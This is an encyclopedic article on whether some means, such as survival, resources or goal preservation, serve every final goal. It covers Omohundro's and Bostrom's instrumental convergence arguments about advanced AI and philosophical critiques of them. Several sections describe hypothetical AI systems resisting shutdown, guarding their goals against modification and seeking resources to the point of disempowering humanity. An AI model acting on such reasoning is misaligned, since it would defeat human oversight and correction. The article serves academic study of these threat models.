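# Universal instrumental values: whether one set of means serves every final goal

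## What universal instrumental values are

A universal instrumental value is a means that serves every final goal. Staying alive is the usual candidate. Someone who wants to compose a symphony, someone who wants revenge and a machine whose only goal is to win at chess will all fall short if they cease to exist tomorrow, and the same seems true if they run out of energy, money or time. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the idea because it might let people predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its goal. Philosophers had used similar ideas long before. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on goods that rational people want whatever else they want.

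Most defenders of universal instrumental values claim only that certain means serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, not that they serve every final goal. Such a means is a convergent instrumental value. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because the same examples illustrate both.

### Means and ends

A final goal, also called a "terminal goal" or "end", is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether a person, an animal or a machine. Instrumental value is the value a thing has for an agent because it helps achieve one of the agent's final goals.

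Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the safety of advanced AI, explains the difference between terminal and instrumental values with a shopping trip in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. You want chocolate, so you plan to drive to the supermarket, and you pocket your keys because you need them to open the car door. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. You no longer have a reason to take the keys, open the car door or drive there, but you still want chocolate, so you order a chocolate pizza instead.

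Yudkowsky also calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a shortcut that sometimes fails. If a state B tends to lead to C however B came about, a planner who wants C can aim at B without working out every consequence afresh. Where B doesn't lead to C, it is worth nothing to that planner. For example, someone who needs to get into a car wants the door open, but wouldn't rip it off with a steam shovel. A universal instrumental value would therefore have to be a B that leads reliably towards every C that anyone could want.

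### Utility and expected utility

Arguments about shared means usually rely on a simple mathematical picture of choice. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the number represents how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

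In Yudkowsky's example, your sister has pneumonia. You assign a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so you give it. Your utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. Penicillin is valuable only because you believe it makes her more likely to live. If you came to believe that it causes pneumonia, you would withhold it, even though your utility function would be unchanged.

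Now suppose that an enemy wants your sister dead, and so assigns 1 to her death and 0 to her survival. For the enemy, giving penicillin scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7, so the drug that serves your goal hinders the enemy's. Yet if neither of you knew what penicillin does, you would both have a reason to find out. People have this kind of knowledge in mind when they speak of a means that serves even opposite goals.

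*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that arguments for shared instrumental goals treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimizer, with one overriding goal that fixes all the others. On its account, an agent has many values at once, different contexts trigger different ones, and they often conflict, so the agent has to compromise. It makes a similar point about large language models, whose answers vary with the prompt and can imply inconsistent values. The objection concerns how well the theory fits actual minds and leaves open what would follow for an agent that did fit it.

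### Why shared means would help with prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. We can imagine a brilliant machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

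"Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend than it first appears. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan extremely well without fully understanding them.

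The orthogonality thesis implies that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its high intelligence, but Bostrom describes three ways we might still predict its behavior. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, although the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Both of these methods require information about the individual machine. The third requires much less, because some things are useful for so many goals that we can expect an agent to seek them even when we know virtually nothing about its final goals. He thinks this method works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would be useful to it.

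The predictions would still be coarse. Bostrom warns that a very capable agent might, for example, seek resources in a way nobody had thought of.

### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew up the first influential list. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008, is about "drives" that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a short talk on the paper, which Omohundro (2009) put online as *AGI-08 Talk*, he reasons mostly from a robot whose sole goal is to play chess. The list runs as follows:

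- Systems will model themselves and improve themselves, because a better algorithm or a faster rate of learning raises performance for the whole of the future.
- They will clarify their goals, express them as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles and use up its resources for nothing.
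- They will protect their utility functions from modification, since a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against everything it now wants. They will also guard the means by which they measure utility, because a robot that merely increments its own counter of games won plays no chess.
- They will protect themselves, because a chess robot that somebody has switched off plays no more games.
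- They will acquire resources (space, time, matter and free energy) and use them efficiently, because almost every goal goes better with more of them.

Omohundro's list of drives changed between papers. An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also lists four, but replaces creativity with self-improvement and includes protection of the utility function in self-protection.

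Bostrom followed in 2012 with a list of five instrumental values and a general claim that he named the instrumental convergence thesis. According to Bostrom, attaining such values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The first is self-preservation, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. The second is what he calls goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's present final goals, since an agent is more likely to promote those goals later if it still has them. The third is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. The fourth is better technology, which gives the agent more efficient ways of turning what it has into what it values. The last is acquiring resources, which a technologically mature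 agent could convert into almost anything, including computers, defences or living beings.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that people sometimes struggle to resist. He points out that filing a tax return is useful for many human purposes, but nobody has a drive to do it. A convergent instrumental value need not feel like anything to the agent; it only has to follow from the agent's calculation of what will work.

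### Where the names come from

The idea predates both lists. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described "convergent subgoals", which arise under many different overall goals even if no designer puts them there. His main example was acquiring personal effectiveness. More exactly, he thought that a typical goal-directed system has reason to want the future to contain some effective entity with the same goals, whether that is the system itself or a newcomer from the star Aldebaran. Survival is merely the simplest way to ensure that such an entity exists.

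A designer might welcome some of his convergent subgoals, such as curiosity and self-enhancement, but would want to avoid others, such as converting human bodies into computing material. He also stated that "convergent" does not mean "for all goal systems". A mind whose goal is to end its own existence will not adopt survival as a subgoal, and a mind that can achieve its goal once and for all has no instrumental reason to survive afterwards.

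Several other labels were in use by 2008. A blogger writing as Roko used "universal instrumental values" to mean roughly the things that a supermajority of agents would do as means, and he proposed that we adopt them as ends. Richard Hollerith had written about "goal system zero", which directs an agent to make the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust, and to refine that process's model of reality. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), Tim Tyler suggested that these were synonyms for Omohundro's drives and for what he called "god's utility function". He was pleased that "several people have converged on the same idea".

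Tyler was right about the content, since security, resources and knowledge recur under all the labels, but the writers made quite different claims about it. Omohundro was predicting how machines will behave, and he thought the likely result harmful unless designers took precautions. Roko and Hollerith were making recommendations. Tyler was concerned with competition, and argues in a separate essay, *Handicapped Superintelligence*, that almost any deviation from god's utility function is likely to be a competitive weakness if a civilization ever meets a rival. One can accept Omohundro's prediction and reject the other two positions. Marcello, another commenter on Yudkowsky's reply, gave a reason for caution about the recommendations, which was that destroying all agents with different aims would seem to have instrumental value as well. Someone answered that this looks useful only if one ignores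 its drawbacks.

### Three questions

Yudkowsky's reply to Roko contains a quick argument that no means is needed for every goal. Whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose utility function consists of the instruction not to press it, so no button exists that all possible minds would press. This rules out any specific act as a universal means. It less clearly rules out conditions that an agent must meet to act at all, since even the mind that avoids the button has to be capable of avoiding it.

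If "every goal" is too strong, "most goals" needs a definition, and the usual wordings don't give one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several: Adam Bales and colleagues write of "a wide variety of final goals", Leonard Dung of a wide range of goals and situations, and Richard Ngo and Bales of "almost any final goal". Bostrom writes "almost any" when he introduces the thesis and "a wide range" when he states it. There are infinitely many possible goals, so calling some share of them a majority requires a way of weighting them. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), imagines an agent with a randomly drawn goal, that is, a utility function picked from a stated probability distribution. He then distinguishes cases in which this agent is at least as likely to choose one option as another, more likely to choose it, or almost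 certain to choose it.

Finally, there are some grounds to doubt that these means form one well-specified set with a fixed ranking. The lists differ, and Yudkowsky asked why Roko's includes "creativity" but not "drive a car", when nearly every intelligent agent has a use for travelling from place to place. In his view, the number of agents that do X is well defined only once someone has chosen how to weight the agents and how to divide events into kinds. Even an agreed list would not settle how much of each thing an agent will seek, or what it will give up first when two items conflict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the point about quantity by noting that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, which is very different from pursuing them to the point of catastrophe.

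## Needed for every goal or useful for most

People who call something a universal or convergent means may be making any of four claims about it. With money as the example, these are:

- Money is needed for every goal. Without it, nobody can achieve anything.
- Money is useful for every goal. Whatever you want, you are more likely to get it if you have money.
- Money is useful for most goals. The same is true of most things you might want, though not of all of them.
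- Money is worth pursuing for most goals. For most things you might want, it makes sense to go out and get money, even after you count what it costs to get and what else you could be doing.

Leaving aside goals that nobody could achieve, anything needed for every goal is useful for every goal, and anything useful for every goal is useful for most. The reverse is not true in either case. A car is useful but not necessary to a commuter who could also take the bus, and something can help with most goals while ruining a few.

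"Worth pursuing for most goals" doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it also depends on how much effort the thing takes to get. Something useful for every goal could take so much effort that few agents should bother. The exception is something needed for every goal. An agent who lacks it will achieve nothing, and so has nothing to lose by trying to get it. The strongest claim is appealing partly because, if it were true, nobody would have to ask whether the effort was worthwhile.

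Writers on convergence differ over which claim they mean. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney counts something as a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely than not to pursue it. This is a version of "worth pursuing for most goals", because his agent chooses between whole branches of a decision tree, which include the drawbacks of pursuing it. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets a similar standard: a strategy is convergent only if, for the vast majority of goals, the best plan an agent can find uses it. A strategy that is merely better than nothing doesn't qualify. Buying a plane ticket for $20,000 would get you to San Francisco, but buying one from somebody else for $400 would be better. By this standard, "acquire resources" is much more likely to qualify than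 "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", because the narrower a strategy is, the more likely it is that some alternative is better.

### Useful compared with what

The $20,000 ticket is useful compared with staying at home but wasteful compared with the cheaper ticket. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that claims about what furthers a goal always involve such a comparison, and that the usual arguments for convergence leave it out.

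It seems natural to say that an act furthers a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison. Sharadin tests three possible baselines using the example of Artie, an imaginary academic who wants a job at Princeton.

An act can further Artie's goal without making success more likely than it would be if he did nothing. Suppose somebody has fixed the competition so that Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then furthers his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

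Perhaps, instead, the act must make success more likely than it would be if Artie didn't perform it. Suppose that an email to either the department chair or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and that Artie would write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees the job but doesn't make it any more likely, so by this definition it doesn't serve the goal.

The remaining answer compares the probability after the act with the probability before it. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. The chance of tenure is 95% with regular publication, 75% with sporadic publication and 0.1% with none. Artie is conscientious, and the probabilities of adopting these three habits are 88%, 10% and 2%. Before Artie decides, then, the chance of tenure is

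0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.91

Sporadic publication would lower this to 0.75, so under the definition it works against tenure. Sharadin finds that absurd and prefers to say that an act furthers a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing sporadically furthers Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

A harmless truth can sound alarming when the comparison in it is left out. Unless Brett wants to die, cooking and eating people will serve his goals better than cooking and eating poison. If we leave out the poison, we get the claim that almost every goal gives Brett a reason to cook and eat people. This doesn't make him dangerous, because he will hardly ever have to choose between the two.

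Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. For almost any goal, acquiring an extreme amount is better than acquiring none, but it is not always better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class will fail if they become too rich. Bostrom partly answers the gum example by arguing that an agent with spare resources can use them to check repeatedly that it has achieved its goal. But he grants that this makes sense only if the agent doesn't have to give up anything it values for the extra resources.

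### From helping to pursuing

Bostrom combines two of the four claims in his statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, where he infers from the usefulness of certain means that many agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates the two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He uses the name "convergent instrumental value thesis" for the claim that having resources, technology and so on would probably be valuable for Sia. He keeps Bostrom's name, the "instrumental convergence thesis", for the claim that it will probably be rational for Sia to pursue them.

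Gallow finds the thesis about value plausible for some of the things on Bostrom's list, but he denies that the thesis about pursuit follows from it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it and he would probably fail. Sharadin would likewise happily possess many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

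People who say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain resources may mean that resources would help it or that it would be rational for the machine to pursue them, and the phrase makes the difference easy to miss. Gallow accuses them of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and relying on a bolder one the rest of the time.

Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources or technology so easily that it would have little reason not to. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small for Sia has already assumed something about what Sia wants. This seems only partly right. Whether an agent minds spending an hour on a side project depends on its desires, but how many hours the project takes and how likely it is to fail depend on its abilities. Bostrom's argument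 that resources would be easy to get is mainly about abilities. He expects that an agent with mature technology could colonize much of the observable universe by building and launching one self-reproducing probe.

David Thorstad makes nearly the same division in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and then adds a third thesis:

- Goal Realization: several values would increase the chances of an agent's achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
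- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several values.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Many writers since Bostrom define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Thorstad objects that Goal Realization is about goals while Goal Pursuit is about agents, and agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his view, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that artificial agents will care so little about everything else that they will be willing to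 disempower humanity to gain power.

The bank and billionaire examples illustrate different obstacles. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with robbing the bank, so only his other final goals stop him. His example therefore tells us little about the kind of agent Bostrom usually imagines, such as a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi. Gallow is deterred from seeking a fortune by time and risk, which can matter even to an agent with a single goal. He supposes that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

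Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also raises the question of how much power an agent will seek. Very few people seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people don't expect to succeed, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

### No act suits every goal

Claims about every goal are the easiest to test, since a single exception refutes them. Yudkowsky's example is a green button that some possible mind will always refuse to press, and the same kind of exception exists for any other act. The Arbital entry argues more generally that a universal claim about all possible minds has many chances to be false, because there are so many of them. Superconducting cables may be an excellent way to carry energy for almost any project, but they are useless to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without using superconductors.

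Gallow's Proposition 1 uses only goals about what acts bring about. For any two acts in a one-off decision whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many such goals make the first act better than the second, and infinitely many make it worse. The proposition therefore avoids a possible objection to goals like shunning the green button, which is that they are made to fit the act under discussion and that a mind with such a goal wants hardly anything from the world.

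To see why, let X be some state of the world, such as a certain forest still standing a century from now. Suppose that act A makes X 70% likely and act B makes it 40% likely. An agent who wants the forest to survive might assign a utility of 1 to X and 0 to anything else:

EU(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

EU(B) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

This agent prefers A. An agent who wants the forest gone assigns 0 to X and 1 to anything else:

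EU(A) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

EU(B) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Suppose act A makes a forest 0.3 more likely to survive than act B does. If an agent assigns utility x to the forest's survival and y to its loss, A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.3 × (x − y). The agent therefore prefers A whenever x is greater than y, and B whenever y is greater than x, whatever the exact utilities are. Opposite preferences like these are possible for any two acts that lead to different probabilities. There must be some set of outcomes that A makes more likely than B does, and since probabilities add up to 1, B makes it more likely that the outcome will fall outside that set.

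There are infinitely many such pairs of numbers, which is how Gallow gets "infinitely many" goals. That count is a little inflated, because the pairs all represent the same preferences. An agent who assigns 10 and 2 will make the same choices as one who assigns 1 and 0, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two scales for the same temperatures. But the result is easy to repair if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose that the forest could survive either as wilderness or as a park, and that an agent assigns 1 to wilderness, 0 to no forest and some number p to a park. If A can save the forest only as a park and B can save it only as wilderness, then A scores 0.7 × p and B scores 0.4, so the agent prefers A whenever p is above 4/7. Each value of p between 4/7 and 1 represents a different set of preferences, because agents with different values would disagree about whether a park is better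 than some gamble between wilderness and no forest.

Let A be the act of getting some supposedly universal means, and B the act of doing without it. If A changes what is likely to happen, some goals are better served by B. If it doesn't, A is useful for no goal. So no act with a fixed set of consequences is useful, let alone needed, for every goal. Like the green button, this proof leaves open the conditions an agent must meet to act at all.

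The familiar candidates have exceptions. Self-preservation does not serve a mind that wants to end its own existence, and Gallow describes a stranger exception to goal preservation. Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes Sia want only to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. Sia could keep its present goal forever by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press the left one, which is all it wants to do.

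### Coarse and fine outcomes

Proposition 1 compares acts two at a time. It doesn't follow that every act could be the best of all those available, and whether this is true depends on how we describe outcomes.

Suppose you can choose a piano, a boat or a bicycle, or enter a lottery that gives you one of the three with equal probability. If you assign a utility of 1 to the piano, 0.6 to the boat and 0.2 to the bicycle, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6. That is better than choosing the bicycle, as Proposition 1 leads us to expect, but worse than choosing the piano. No goal makes the lottery strictly better than every other act, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. At best the lottery ties with the other acts, when you like all three prizes equally. Gallow calls the general version of this case Certain and Uncertain Acts.

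The example relies on coarse outcomes, which leave out how you got your prize, so picking a piano and winning one count as the same outcome. Fine outcomes include the act, so these count as different outcomes, and you are free to care about the difference. Someone who likes surprises may prefer the lottery to any of the sure things. Gallow calls decisions with coarse outcomes "small world" and those with fine outcomes "grand world", terms adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage.

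With fine outcomes, Gallow can prove Proposition 2, which states that any available act is the uniquely best one for infinitely many goals. Gallow picks an act, assigns a number x to every outcome in which the agent performs it, and assigns a lower number y to every other outcome. That act then has an expected utility of x, and every other act has y. Coarse outcomes block this proof because two acts can lead to the same outcome. For example, we can't assign a higher number to winning a piano than to choosing one if both count as the same outcome.

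Gallow argues for the fine description of outcomes, because real agents' acts are part of what happens. If we want to know whether a machine that loves calculating pi will stop to turn people into computers, we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would prefer to keep calculating. The drawback is that fine outcomes allow many goals that look like mere labels for behaviour. We can invent a goal that makes any act ideal, and Yudkowsky's mind with its horror of the green button is one example. A person who finds such goals too artificial to count can reject Proposition 2, but still has to deal with Proposition 1, which also holds for coarse outcomes.

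The choice of description matters more once an agent can act in stages. Suppose that in Yudkowsky's case of the sister with pneumonia there are now two unlabelled bottles. One contains penicillin, which would give her a 0.9 chance of living, and the other contains water, which would leave her with a 0.3 chance. If you pick a bottle at random, she has a 0.6 chance. If you test the bottles first, you can give her the penicillin and raise this to 0.9. Her enemy, who wants her dead, has a 0.4 chance of success with a random bottle, and can raise it to 0.7 by testing them and giving her the water. Testing raises each of your chances of success by 0.3, although you want opposite things.

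If the only possible outcomes are that she lives or dies, testing the bottles can't work against anyone's goal, and it helps everyone who cares which happens. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which applies to acts whose consequences are the same whoever performs them. The consequences of testing depend on what the tester does next, and therefore on what the tester wants. The proposition does apply to complete plans, such as "test the bottles and then give her the penicillin", which you like and the enemy doesn't.

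Many of the usual candidates, including knowledge, money and staying alive, owe much of their appeal to the fact that the agent will later use them for whatever it wants. But with fine outcomes there are exceptions again. Somebody might want the sister to recover without anyone having tampered with the bottles, or might prefer not to know what is in them. Bostrom similarly observes that the value of information is never negative in standard models, but that those models assume nobody cares about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and agents can't see into one another's minds.

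### The magic button

Sharadin describes a magic button that seems to avoid all the exceptions. Its only effect is that whoever presses it immediately achieves one of their goals. A chess machine wins its game, and a person who wants revenge gets it. Every agent, whatever its goals, therefore has an instrumental reason to press the button and keep pressing it.

The magic button's effects vary with the goals of the person pressing it, as the effects of testing the bottles do. But testing a bottle is also a definite physical procedure, which we could recognize without knowing why anyone was doing it. We can't describe what the button does in that way, because its effects on a chessboard and on an enemy have nothing in common except that somebody wanted them. The button is universal because it is defined in terms of the presser's goals, and for the same reason we learn almost nothing from it.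 If we knew that a machine of unknown purpose was about to press it, we could predict only that the machine would get something it wanted.

Gallow criticizes some ways of talking about power on similar grounds. If "power" means the ability to pursue your own ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more power is always valuable by definition. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are valuable in the same sense if you give up nothing to have them, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will seek them. And if we don't know what Sia wants, we don't know what its power in this sense would look like, or whether Sia having more of it would leave us with less.

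Even the magic button may not serve every goal, as Sharadin acknowledges in a footnote about technical complications. If an agent's only goal is never to press a magic button, pressing it would have to both fulfil and defeat that goal. The goal of achieving nothing raises a similar problem, since anyone who achieved it would have achieved something. Sharadin thinks an agent could still move closer to that goal by frustrating its other goals, in which case a button that fulfils one of them would move it further away. A more ordinary problem is that the button might achieve one of an agent's goals at the expense of the rest. The agent would then have a reason to press it and perhaps a stronger reason not to.

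If we describe a means without mentioning the agent's goals, as a quantity of energy or a sum of money, it won't be strictly universal, because having it will hinder some possible goals. If we instead define it as whatever serves the agent's goals, it is universal, or very nearly so, but we can't use that description to predict what the agent will do.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists include some means that are the same whatever the agent's goal and others that are defined partly by that goal. Matter and free energy are of the first kind. "Self-improvement" is closer to the second, since it is natural to count a change as an improvement only if it makes the agent better at getting what it wants. Bostrom's treatment of technology moves it toward the second kind too. He points out that the handloom weavers who resisted mechanized looms may have had good reasons, because the looms threatened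 to make their skills obsolete. He concludes that if "technological perfection" is to be a widely convergent goal, we must judge a technology's costs and benefits by the agent's own final values. The weavers are then no counterexample, but we can't tell which technologies an agent will want until we know something about its values.

### Every goal or most goals

Bostrom can accept all of this, because he claimed only "a wide range" of goals and situations, and he listed many exceptions himself. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be intelligent itself, and one with poor technology may gain too little from extra resources to justify gathering them. Sharadin, one of his critics, agrees that one odd goal doesn't refute him. Gallow calls Propositions 1 and 2 "warm-up exercises" and says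 that they don't count against a thesis about what Sia is *likely* to do.

The propositions rule out the claim that a means is useful for every goal, but they don't settle whether it is useful for most goals, because infinitely many goals can still be a tiny share of the total. There are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 0.001, and infinitely many between 0.001 and 1, yet a number drawn uniformly at random from between 0 and 1 will be above 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Similarly, infinitely many goals could count against acquiring resources while almost all goals counted in favour of it, or the other way round. To test the claim about most goals, Gallow has to add assumptions about how probable the various goals are.

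Some of the exceptions, like the horror of green buttons, are contrived, but others are ordinary goals, like fetching milk, buying gum and staying in the middle class.

Whether it matters that a means serves most goals rather than every goal depends on how the claim is used. Sharadin notes that philosophers outside the debate about AI usually call reasons of this type "universal" or even "categorical", and some of them need the claim to hold for every goal. Mark Schroeder, for instance, holds that all our reasons for action come from our desires. People usually take moral reasons to apply to everyone, so Schroeder needs there to be acts that would further any agent's goals. Any possible agent whose goals those acts didn't further would have no such reason to be moral. Someone trying to predict the behaviour of an unknown machine can tolerate exceptions much more easily, since each one only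 makes the prediction somewhat less certain.

A prediction based on what most goals favour is useful only while we don't know what the agent wants. In Arbital's example, an oak tree is extremely important to you. You won't cut it down for the wood, even though most of the other goals you could have had would favour doing so.

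## Whether acting at all requires certain means

No act serves every goal, but acting itself might have requirements. Whether a mind presses Yudkowsky's green button or refuses to, it has to notice the button and then reach out or hold back. If no agent can act without certain means, then every agent would seem to need them, however strange its goal.

### Parts of acting and tools for acting

Philosophers would call taking turns a constitutive requirement of chess because it is part of what playing chess is. Someone who moves pieces whenever they like is not playing chess at all. A chessboard is at most a causal requirement, which means that whether you need one depends on your abilities and on how the world works. Most players need a board, but strong players can play blindfold by calling out their moves.

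Acting seems to have constitutive requirements, which are conditions something must meet to count as acting at all. A rock that rolls downhill isn't acting, because it doesn't select its path in order to get somewhere. Oxygen and money are causal requirements, which can differ between agents. People need oxygen to do anything, but a robot doesn't.

A constitutive requirement has no exceptions, which makes it a promising basis for a universal means. But this also means that any agent now acting already meets it and has nothing left to acquire. At most, the agent might want to make sure that it can still act later.

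An agent may need certain abilities to act for a goal even when the goal could come about without them. Suppose a mind wants only that it never press the green button. It needs some abilities to refuse, but its goal would also be met if somebody switched it off. And someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow needs no abilities at all for that to happen.

### Help from other people

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that everyone has a duty to help others some of the time. Sharadin sets out a common reading of the argument. Human beings have limited bodies and minds, and agents with such limits will sometimes need other people's help, whatever their goals. This gives them an instrumental reason to prefer a world in which people are generally willing to help each other.

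The first premise restricts Kant's argument to limited agents. The argument would not apply to an agent that could do everything it wanted by itself, and it gives no reason to think such an agent is impossible.

The second premise is very plausible for human lives as a whole, since every adult once depended on others as a baby. It is less plausible for each possible goal. Someone whose only goal is to hum a tune once, right now, can do it alone and needs nothing from anyone afterwards. She needed help to grow up, but all humans do, whatever their goals. Some goals even exclude help. A sailor who wants to cross the Atlantic single-handed will fail if somebody comes aboard to steer, although he still benefits from a good boat that other people built.

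Needing help also doesn't entail wanting people to be helpful, since a rich man can buy help and a tyrant can compel it. Kant's conclusion requires the further premise that these methods will sometimes fail or not be worth using. That is true for nearly everyone, but because of human circumstances rather than the nature of action itself.

Some of Kant's readers focus on needs that people must meet to keep setting goals at all, such as a drowning child's need for rescue. The argument then depends less on what a person happens to want, but it still depends on whether the person's goals require them to keep setting goals, and some goals don't require this.

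### Reasons that any desire would support

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder starts from the view that all reasons depend on desires and tries to find reasons that everyone has. His *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) introduces this view with two men invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. If all reasons work like Ronnie's, it is hard to see how anything could be a reason for both men whatever they are like.

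Schroeder answers that some reasons are "massively overdetermined", a phrase that Evers (2009) quotes and examines in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*. In a small-scale example, Susan wants to drink coffee and talk philosophy. There is coffee in the lounge, and philosophers gather where there is coffee, so both desires give her a reason to go there, and she would keep that reason if she lost one of them. A reason for everyone would be one that you kept however much your desires changed, as long as you still wanted something.

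His main example is the reason to believe a proposition only if it is true. Mary wants new shoes. If she is wrong about one thing, she may become wrong about others, and one of those errors may eventually make it harder for her to buy shoes. The argument relies on three premises. First, you have a reason to do whatever promotes something you desire. Second, an act promotes an outcome if it makes that outcome even very slightly more likely than doing nothing would. Third, avoiding error makes anything you could desire at least slightly more likely.

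Evers objects that if the second premise were true, nobody could have a reason to do nothing, which is the same objection Sharadin makes using Artie. Evers also attacks the third premise, using the example of a true but very abstract metaphysical proposition. He supposes that believing it is as likely to affect Mary's shopping as not believing it is to leave her shopping unaffected, and concludes that the belief doesn't make her more likely to get the shoes.

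These seem to be the wrong probabilities to compare. Schroeder should compare Mary's chance of getting her shoes with the belief to her chance without it. But a similar objection still works. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the belief will prevent a mistake that would have lost her the shoes, and an equal chance that it will get her so absorbed in metaphysics that she reaches the shop after it closes. These effects cancel out, so the belief doesn't make her more likely to get the shoes. Schroeder needs the help to outweigh the harm for every truth and every desire, and nothing seems to guarantee this.

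Someone who wants only to snap her fingers once, now, is a plainer exception, because no truth about metaphysics will help her. A patient who wants to believe he will recover, whether or not he will, may be less likely to succeed if he believes only what is true. Schroeder's own wording, "any (or virtually any) possible desire", allows for such exceptions.

Even without exceptions, the argument would show only that true beliefs are useful for every goal. Mary doesn't need them all to buy shoes, since people with many false beliefs do so every day. Schroeder argues separately that a reason can be weighty even if the act hardly promotes the desire behind it. This matters for his defense of morality, but much less for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that could improve its chances by one in a million with one act can usually improve them more with another.

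### Freedom and well-being

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made a stronger claim in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The entry *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes freedom and well-being, on his view, as "the generally necessary conditions of successful agency". By freedom he means controlling your behavior by your own unforced choice. Well-being includes life and the other basic conditions and abilities that action depends on. In a reply to critics, Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, summarizes the argument, whose opening steps are:

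1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good, by whatever standard I am using.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary conditions of my acting for purposes.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

He then argues that I must claim a right to these goods and grant the same right to everyone else. These further steps all depend on the fourth, which depends on the third.

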